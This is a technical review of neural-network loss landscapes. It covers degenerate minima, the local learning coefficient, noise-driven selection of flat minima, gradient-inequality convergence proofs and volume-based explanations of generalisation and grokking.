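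In 2018 two groups, one led by Felix Draxler and the other by Timur Garipov, studied image classifiers trained from different random starts. The loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line between two such networks. Both groups then moved the intermediate points to lower the loss, and found curved paths on which the training loss stayed close to its value at the ends. Garipov's group found that a path with a single bend was enough.

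The curved paths suggest that the walls Liao and Poggio found between distant solutions do not enclose separate basins. They are also evidence against 2^100,000 separate zero-error regions, and are consistent with Nguyen's connectivity theorem for wide networks. However, a low-loss path is weaker evidence than a path of minima, because its points need not be critical points. Low-loss paths between good solutions also do not rule out non-zero local minima elsewhere.

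### The local learning coefficient

Counting zero eigenvalues is a crude measure of degeneracy, because it treats w⁴ in the same way as a function that does not depend on w at all. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistical models, offers a finer one. Let w* be a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by at most ε. As ε shrinks,

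V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, adds a slowly varying correction. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

At a non-degenerate minimum, the region with error below ε is an ellipsoid whose width in each of the K directions is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(K/2), so λ = K/2. When the zero-error minima form a smooth surface of dimension K − bN with positive curvature across it, the width shrinks with ε in only bN directions, so λ = bN/2, which does not depend on the number of spare weights. Small examples show how λ differs from a count of zero eigenvalues.

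| Loss and minimum | Zero eigenvalues | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² at the origin | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| (ab − 1)² at any minimum | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| (ab)² at the origin | 2 of 2 | 1/2 (with m = 2) |
| w⁴ at zero | 1 of 1 | 1/4 |

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for a few types of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the general definition, which uses a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of powers. It then derives explicit upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer.

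A network with one input, 100 tanh units and one output has 200 weights. If the true function is zero everywhere, the whole Hessian is zero at the point where every weight is zero, so its eigenvalues don't show how fast the volume shrinks. For this case, Kurumadani's rule adds up the orders of the non-zero derivatives of tanh at zero (1, 3, 5 and so on) until the sum reaches the number of input weights, 100. The first ten orders sum to exactly 100, and the bound on λ is half of ten, or 5. A non-degenerate minimum with 200 weights would have λ = 100. With a single input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with the exact value from earlier work.

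#### Estimating it by sampling

For large networks researchers estimate λ by sampling. They draw weight settings near w* from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where nβ sets how strongly low loss is favoured and γ is the strength of a leash that keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss over the samples. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes SGD steps and adds random noise to each.

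For a quadratic loss with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the result is

½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

A direction adds one half to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/nβ and almost nothing if it is far below. With finite settings, the estimate therefore separates directions by whether their curvature is above or below this threshold, not by whether it is zero.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) applied such an estimator to models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from the Pythia family of open language models. They set nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which puts the threshold in the quadratic formula at a curvature of 10, so a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would count about 1% as much as a very steep one. They ran four chains of only 100 to 200 steps, which took about three and a half hours on one processor for the largest model.

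One check compared the estimates with how far the weights could be compressed, by rounding them to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. A less degenerate solution should need a finer grid. Over long stretches of training, the required number of grid intervals grew linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98 for the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) included in the fits. The estimates therefore seem to track a real property of the network, at least across checkpoints of the same model.

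In all but the smallest models, the estimate rose smoothly during training, so the weights became less degenerate by this measure as the loss fell. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which associates the lowest loss with the most degeneracy, because the proposition compares minima and these measurements are from points along a training run.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems behind the estimator's sampler assume conditions that some networks do not meet. They also report that the choice of β changes the estimate, although in theory it should not, and that the one value the theory recommends makes the sampling unstable.

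#### The billion-weight study

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined these problems in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. At 154 checkpoints, they varied each of the 144 components (attention heads and the blocks between attention layers) one at a time, using nested brackets as the test text.

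The measurements compared a changed model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the text. By that measure every checkpoint is an exact zero-error minimum, however badly it predicts the text. The coefficient λ then describes the set of weights that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If the rank of the first derivatives of the predictions is constant near the checkpoint, λ is half that rank.

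Ji and colleagues' main warning is about the sampler. Under standard settings it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Restraining it strongly enough to prevent this made the samples depend almost entirely on the restraint rather than the loss. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed.

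Inside that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the estimate was in effect a count of directions with curvature above the threshold. The count grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the inverse threshold, so lowering the threshold a hundredfold raised the count about 16 times. Under the volume law, the estimate should converge to a single number in the limit, but it did not level off over the range that Ji and colleagues measured. This agrees with the smooth power-law tail that Meterez and colleagues found.

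They also show that the statistic can be negative when w* is not a minimum. For example, the loss (u − 3)²/2 falls as u increases from 0 to 3, so samples centred on u = 0 can have a lower average loss than u = 0 itself. Trained language models have negative Hessian eigenvalues, so this caveat applies to estimates based on their ordinary loss.

### Tokens and weights

The equation count assumes more weights than fitting conditions, and language models are far from meeting this assumption in their main training phase. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 168 million weights on about 18 tokens per weight, following a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per weight makes training efficient. Much larger models have similar ratios. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives 671 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 tokens per weight.

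Counting one condition per token favours the premise, because the model predicts a probability for each of the 8,192 tokens in its vocabulary. Each position in the text can therefore add up to 8,191 to the rank of the gradient-product part of the Hessian. Over 3 billion tokens, these maximum contributions total about 146,000 times the number of weights. Neighbouring predictions overlap heavily, so the number of independent conditions is far smaller, but the rank bound no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues.

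The equations also contradict one another. The same few words can continue in different ways in different documents, and no choice of weights can predict both continuations with certainty from the same input. Meterez and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of their runs and found that it levelled off at about 2.50, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 8% on average (a geometric mean). A larger model would reach a lower loss, but not zero.

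If a network has no zero-error minimum, the error-weighted part of the Hessian remains and can add curvature in the flat directions, even at the best available solutions. The measured spectra look consistent with this, since the full Hessian's tail declines more slowly than that of the gradient-product part, with an exponent of 0.65 against 0.96. The only flat directions certain to remain are those created by the architecture, for example by the symmetry of the attention heads or by units that are never active.

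The original premise is more plausible in fine-tuning, where engineers continue training a finished model on a small data set. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model with 335 million weights by adjusting only 200 parameters and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. If 200 parameters can nearly solve a task, almost all of the 335 million directions remain free, at least approximately.

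## Whether degeneracy explains why gradient descent reaches low error

Even if every zero-error minimum lay in a flat region and every non-zero minimum were an isolated point, we would still need to explain why gradient descent ends in the flat regions. Zhang and colleagues, in Poggio's group, take their explanation from statistical physics. They compare SGD to a particle that moves downhill while random collisions push it around. In the long run, such a particle spends most of its time in regions that have both low loss and large volume, and a degenerate minimum has more low-loss volume around it than an isolated one.

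### The volume argument

The gradient on a small batch of examples equals the gradient on the whole training set plus a sampling error. Zhang and colleagues treat this error as random noise, and their histograms of single gradient components do look roughly like bell curves. Suppose that the steps are small and that the noise is independent from step to step and equally strong in every direction and at every point. The weights then follow the Langevin equation, the physicists' model of a jostled particle. After a long enough time, the probability density of finding the weights at w is proportional to

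exp(−L(w)/T),

where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise.

The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. Near an isolated minimum with loss L₀ and Hessian H, the loss is approximately quadratic, and the total probability is proportional to

exp(−L₀/T) (2πT)^(K/2) / √(det H).

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* and similar papers use this formula for SGD, but it breaks down at a degenerate minimum, where det H is zero. For a smooth set of zero-error minima, the flat directions need separate treatment. If the set has volume V and the curvature across it is H⊥ throughout, its total probability is proportional to

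V (2πT)^(bN/2) / √(det H⊥).

Each constrained direction contributes a factor of √T. The isolated minimum has K such directions and the zero-error set has only bN, so the set's advantage over the isolated minimum grows as the temperature falls. With K = 1,000 weights and bN = 500 conditions, a tenfold drop in temperature multiplies this advantage by 10²⁵⁰. The exponents K/2 and bN/2 are the local learning coefficients of the two kinds of minimum.

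The factor exp(−L₀/T) also favours the zero-error set, and for non-zero minima it shrinks faster than any power of T as T approaches zero. Isolated zero-error minima would therefore also outweigh non-zero minima at a low enough temperature. Degeneracy is decisive only when the minima have equal or similar losses, but Proposition 1 compares minima with different losses.

At a fixed temperature, the comparison depends on the size of the flat set as well as the number of zero eigenvalues. For example, a network might have 1,000 weights, 500 conditions, T = 0.01, L₀ = 1 and a curvature of 1 in every constrained direction. If the zero-error set is a flat 500-dimensional ball of radius 10, it holds about 10⁴⁷⁶ times as much probability as the isolated minimum. If the radius is 1, the isolated minimum holds about 10²⁴ times as much as the ball. Noise moves the weights around the isolated minimum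 by about 0.1 in each direction, which gives a distance of about 2.2 over 500 directions, more than the radius of the smaller ball.

### The group's experiments

Zhang and colleagues simulated Langevin dynamics on artificial losses with one to five weights. One loss had two wells of equal depth, one twice as wide as the other in every dimension. If the wells are scaled copies of each other, the wide one should hold 67% of the probability with one weight and 97% with five. The simulated weights concentrated in the wide well as the number of weights grew. On another loss, under both SGD and Langevin dynamics, the weights were more often in a degenerate minimum than in a non-degenerate one of the same depth. These simulations support the part of the argument about equally deep minima, but do not test whether noise carries the weights from a minimum with non-zero error to one with zero error.

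They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with extra Gaussian noise in every step. Training went much as it did with ordinary SGD, and the error on held-out images was slightly lower.

They measured flatness in real networks as the distance the weights can move in a random direction before the loss changes by 0.05. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on random ones.

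| Training labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.4 | 17.0 |
| Random | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Both kinds of label impose the same number of conditions on the weights, so K − bN cannot explain these differences. The distance depends on the size of the positive curvatures and the scale of the weights, and counting equations determines neither.

### How SGD's noise differs from Langevin noise

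Zhang and colleagues point out that the noise in an SGD step is proportional to the step size η, whereas Langevin noise is proportional to its square root. Matching the two gives a temperature of

T = ηs²/(2B),

where B is the batch size and s² is the variance of a gradient component between examples. With η = 0.1, B = 100 and s² = 1, the temperature is 0.0005. It falls to zero if the step size does.

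The noise is also far from uniform. At a zero-error minimum, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears. SGD that reaches such a point stops there, as full-batch gradient descent does, instead of moving along the flat directions. It therefore never samples the set of zero-error minima in proportion to its volume.

At a typical non-zero minimum, the examples' gradients cancel without each being zero, so a step on a small batch still moves the weights. SGD can therefore leave a non-zero minimum but not a zero-error one. This is a good reason to expect noise to help training reach zero error, but the argument depends on the errors that remain at non-zero minima and would apply equally if the zero-error minima were isolated.

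Some losses have no long-run distribution. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the valley around the hyperbola ab = 1 extends forever and narrows only in proportion to 1/|a|, so the integral of exp(−L/T) is infinite. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weights wrap around, as on a torus, and report that the change hardly affects their simulations.

### Time and basins

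Even with ideal Langevin noise, the weights may not reach equilibrium in a practical amount of time. In the earlier example with an isolated minimum inside a ring of zero-error minima, 63% of starting points led to the isolated one. At a temperature of 0.1, the formulas above give that minimum only about six millionths of the equilibrium probability. But weights that settle there must cross a barrier of height 3 to leave. Hendrik Kramers's standard escape-rate formula gives an average wait of about 4 × 10¹¹ units of time, or about 4 × 10¹³ steps of size 0.01. Any run of practical length would end where gradient descent without noise would have ended.

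A minimum's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, and its size is a different quantity from the volume near the bottom. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) notes that a basin can have "vanishing volume yet still attract a large fraction of trajectories". Poggio and Liao connect the two quantities by assuming that deeper minima have broader basins, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Safran and Shamir's experiments show that this assumption can fail. When 20 student neurons learned from 19 teacher neurons, nearly half of the runs ended at isolated non-zero minima.

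SGD on real networks does not seem to reach equilibrium either. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on MNIST and copied the weights at various moments. They then trained each copy with full-batch gradient descent, which moved it down the valley it was already in. They compared the resulting solutions by which test images each one got wrong. Copies from early in training ended at different solutions, while those taken after a certain "freezing time" all ended at similar ones.

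In most settings, across step sizes from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, SGD had settled into one valley by the time it classified every training image correctly. It settled later with larger steps or smaller batches. SGD therefore settles early, while the loss is still falling, which leaves little opportunity for the volume near the final minima to affect the outcome through a long-run distribution.

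Before freezing, SGD did tend to move to flatter valleys. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise that is stronger in steep directions. Their measure of flatness uses only the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, so it depends on the steepest directions and not on the number of zero eigenvalues. The solutions they compared also all had zero training error, so the preference for flat valleys cannot explain how training reached zero error.

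Training can reach zero classification error without noise, as Liao and Poggio's full-batch runs did at effectively zero temperature. Noise mattered more for new images, where test error was about 40% with full-batch descent and 32% with SGD.

### A gradient inequality near the starting point

Another explanation does not compare minima at all. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, start from the inequality

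‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w),

with μ greater than zero. It says that the slope can be small only where the loss is small. In a region where it holds, every critical point has zero loss, so there are no saddles or non-zero minima, flat or otherwise. *Fit without fear* (2021) traces the condition to work by Boris Polyak in 1963.

With very small steps, the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇L‖² per unit of time. The inequality therefore gives

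L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−μt),

and the path to the minimum is no longer than 2√(L(0)/μ). If the inequality holds within that distance of the start, the run cannot leave the region and must reach zero error. Liu and colleagues prove corresponding results for gradient descent and SGD with finite steps, using a ball whose radius is proportional to 1/μ. The region does not have to contain a solution by assumption, because the inequality implies that one exists.

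The two-weight network satisfies ‖∇L‖² = 4(a² + b²)L. From a start at (1, 0.5), both weights grow, so the inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ μL holds with μ = 5 for the whole run. The loss must therefore fall from 0.25 to below 0.00002 within two units of time. The run ends at about (1.20, 0.83), which is 0.39 from the start, and the bound on the path length is 0.45. The origin, which is the saddle, is the only point where the inequality fails for every μ > 0.

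#### Where μ comes from

For the loss ½Σe_i², the gradient is Σe_i ∇f_i. Its squared length depends on the errors and on a table Θ, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product ∇f_i · ∇f_j. This table is called the tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue is λ, then

‖∇L‖² = eᵀΘe ≥ λ Σe_i² = 2λL,

so the inequality holds with μ = λ and some room to spare. The eigenvalue is positive exactly when the N gradients ∇f_i are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as fitting conditions. It does not matter what the targets are.

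Liu and colleagues prove the inequality for wide networks in four steps:

1. At a random Gaussian start, the smallest eigenvalue of Θ is positive, provided the network is wide enough and the training inputs are not degenerate.
2. As the weights move, the gradients ∇f_i change by at most the distance moved times the size of the outputs' second derivatives.
3. In a network whose output layer is linear and whose layers have the usual scaling, those second derivatives shrink in proportion to 1/√m as the width m grows.
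4. In a wide enough network, Θ therefore barely changes within a ball that covers the whole training path, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above μ.

The third step relies on a 2018 finding by Arthur Jacot and colleagues that the tangent kernel of a very wide network stays almost constant during training. An additional argument extends the result to networks with a non-linear output. The proof assumes twice-differentiable activations, which excludes ReLUs, though Liu and colleagues believe the result also holds for them.

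More weights than the minimum should also speed up training. If the gradients were random Gaussian vectors, the ratio κ of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Θ would satisfy

E[log κ] < 2 log(K/(K − N + 1)) + 5.

For 1,000 examples, the bound is 17.4 with 1,001 weights and 6.4 with 2,000. When the ratio is large, some errors shrink much more slowly than others.

#### What happens to degeneracy

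At a zero-error minimum in such a region, the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of Θ and the rest are zero, as Liao and Poggio expected. But linear independence of the gradients explains both the zero eigenvalues and the fast descent, and the proof does not use the flatness of the minima. Liu and colleagues show that losses with degenerate minima are generally not convex in any neighbourhood of a zero-error minimum, so convergence theorems for convex functions do not apply even locally. For example, the two-weight loss has Hessian eigenvalues of 5.26 and −0.42 at (1.1, 1.1), close to the minimum at (1, 1), so it is not convex there.

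The inequality must fail at every non-zero minimum. At the earlier minimum of the network of exponential units, all the hidden weights are zero, so each ∇f_i is a combination of the same two vectors. The three gradients are therefore dependent, and they sum to zero when weighted by their errors. Liu and colleagues count equations and expect the points with dependent gradients to form a set of dimension N − 1 in a K-dimensional space. This set has zero volume, but training can converge to it from a surrounding region of positive volume.

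#### Limits of the explanation

The theorem covers a neighbourhood of a random start in a sufficiently wide network, where the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Networks in practice often learn new features, and the proof does not cover those that do because it relies on a nearly constant Θ. The inequality could still hold along their training paths.

The argument also requires at least as many weights as fitting conditions. Liao and Poggio's CIFAR-10 network has fewer, so its tangent kernel always has zero eigenvalues. Large language models are pretrained on many more tokens than they have weights. For systems that are "almost" overparameterised, Liu and colleagues propose that the inequality might hold only while the loss is above some threshold. The loss would then fall quickly to that threshold, and any local minima would lie below it. They prove approximate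 convergence under this condition, but only conjecture that large networks meet it.

### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn

A favourable arrangement of minima does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach low error efficiently. The tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues have a population loss with no bad valleys, yet gradient descent cannot efficiently train them to learn an unknown parity function.

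The stronger theorem, that local minima are global, holds only at minimum-norm points. A weight setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) has minimum norm, with a sum of 2, but (2, 0.5) does not, with a sum of 4.25. Flat non-zero minima may exist at points that do not have minimum norm.

The condition is less restrictive than it looks. With very small steps, a run that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at minimum-norm points, just as a² − b² stays constant in the two-weight network. A penalty on squared weights drives any run towards these points exponentially fast. Furman and colleagues checked the two main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

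Furman and colleagues represent parity by encoding 0 as the vector (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), and using one of the network's maps for each logical gate. A tree of such gates can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. For parity of 40 inputs, the tree has 39 maps with 8 weights each, or 312 weights. Inserting an invertible 2 × 2 matrix and its inverse at any of the 38 internal connections leaves the function unchanged, so each global minimum has at least 152 zero Hessian eigenvalues.

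Gradient descent can therefore fail even when the global minima are degenerate and there are no bad valleys. Furman and colleagues suspect that the very flat saddle at the half-learned solution causes the failure, but they do not prove that training passes near it. The hardness theorem concerns an unknown parity from a whole class, so it does not rule out learning particular parities quickly.

The gradient inequality does not contradict this result, because the population loss covers about a trillion possible inputs and the network has only 312 weights. A wide network trained on a few thousand examples of parity could satisfy the inequality and fit them all quickly, but the theorem does not imply that it would give correct answers on new inputs.

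### Low test error

Researchers also use volume to explain why networks that fit their training data often work on new data. Experiments on this question compare only networks that already fit the training data, so they do not show how training reached that fit.

#### Sampling weights at random

Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that, among networks with zero training error, those that generalise well occupy far more of weight space than those that don't. If so, training would find networks that generalise well even if it were not biased towards them. To test this, they drew weights at random, kept only the draws that classified every training example correctly, and compared these with networks trained by SGD. They reported that the two groups had similar test accuracy at similar normalised loss.

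Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method, trained on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, random sampling averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD averaged 83.6%. With a standard initialisation that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random sampling hardly changed.

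Large starting weights produce large output scores, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradients become tiny once the predicted labels are correct. SGD then effectively stops with some examples close to the boundary between classes. The scale of the weights does not affect random sampling, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change a ReLU network's classifications. Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as those found by SGD occupy only a small part of the zero-error region. Making the networks wider improved SGD's solutions but not the random ones, while making them deeper made both worse.

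This method is practical only for tiny training sets. If the labels came from fair coin tosses, a network would have a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 examples. Zero-error regions can therefore be flat in many directions and still occupy a tiny fraction of weight space. Yet gradient descent reaches them within a few passes through the data.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that Chiang and colleagues' results come from the architecture more than from the loss landscape. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared loss gives the same results, but replacing the network with one designed to have no preference for simple functions does not.

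#### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images and ten classes. They used networks in which each weight is +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations it has visited less often, until it has visited all of them about equally. They then found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors.

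The table shows how many percentage points higher the test accuracy was after full-batch gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Training images | MNIST: base | MNIST: deeper | MNIST: wider | Fashion: base | Fashion: deeper | Fashion: wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.2 | 25.7 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
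| 600 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows, though it rose again for the deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues use this trend to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study of larger training sets, in which typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as trained ones. Their own experiments use at most 600 images, and gradient descent still did better in every case at that size. Because binary weights have no flat directions in the sense of zero eigenvalues, these results are evidence about volume, not degeneracy.

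#### A proof for randomly chosen solutions

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a randomly chosen solution can generalise. They choose a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly from all those with bounded weights that fit N training examples to within a tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can produce the targets, the probability that the large network's error on a new input exceeds the tolerance is at most about wdWD/N, ignoring constants and logarithms.

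The proof works because the small network can be placed inside the large one in very many ways. Each weight can also vary slightly without spoiling the fit, so the good solutions have positive volume. This volume far exceeds that of solutions that fit the examples but fail on new inputs.

The bound's hidden factors are large. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the large network has about 9 million weights and the theorem's logarithmic factor alone is about 72. The bound is therefore uninformative until N exceeds about 7 million, not counting a further constant that grows with the number of inputs. It improves substantially on counting weights only in much wider networks. A version for corrupted labels gives an error of about W times the corrupted fraction, so at this width it is also uninformative if more than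 one label in 1,000 is wrong.

Madhow and Wang use this method to try to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's. They do not claim that anyone could train a network with it.

#### Moving within the flat region

Some solutions with zero training error generalise better than others, and Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2017) show in *Theory of Deep Learning III* that noise can move a network from a better one to a worse one. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 passes through the data. After every 100 further passes, they disturbed the weights with noise a quarter as large as the typical weight in each layer. The training loss recovered each time, but the weights grew and the test loss kept rising.

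When a trained network's weights are disturbed, retraining undoes only the displacement along steep directions. The displacement along flat directions remains, so repeated disturbances add up to a random walk along them. Where a solution lies along its flat directions therefore depends on the starting weights and the path taken. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, however large the set of other exact fits.

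#### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes this as a move from one zero-error basin to a more degenerate one, which has a smaller local learning coefficient λ. In Bayesian statistics, a basin with training loss L on n examples has a free energy of about nL + λ log n, and basins with lower free energy are more probable. If two basins fit the data equally well, the more degenerate one should therefore become increasingly probable relative to the other as n grows.

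Networks with squaring units were trained to add numbers modulo a prime p, and the results were averaged over 100 random starts. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, although training accuracy hardly changed. The sum of the Hessian eigenvalues also rose and then fell, but it rose again once the network had generalised, while λ kept falling. The solution therefore became both more degenerate and more sharply curved.

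The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive support their account less well than their measurements do. In the main experiment, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, λ should be between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a solution that memorises the data. The general formula for the solution that generalises gives about 80,900, which would make that solution less degenerate. It is the more degenerate one only if the final network has fewer than 344 distinct neurons and the rest are idle or repeated. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the width, which they take as evidence against a small solution padded with redundant neurons. They describe the theoretical link between Bayesian preference and SGD as open.
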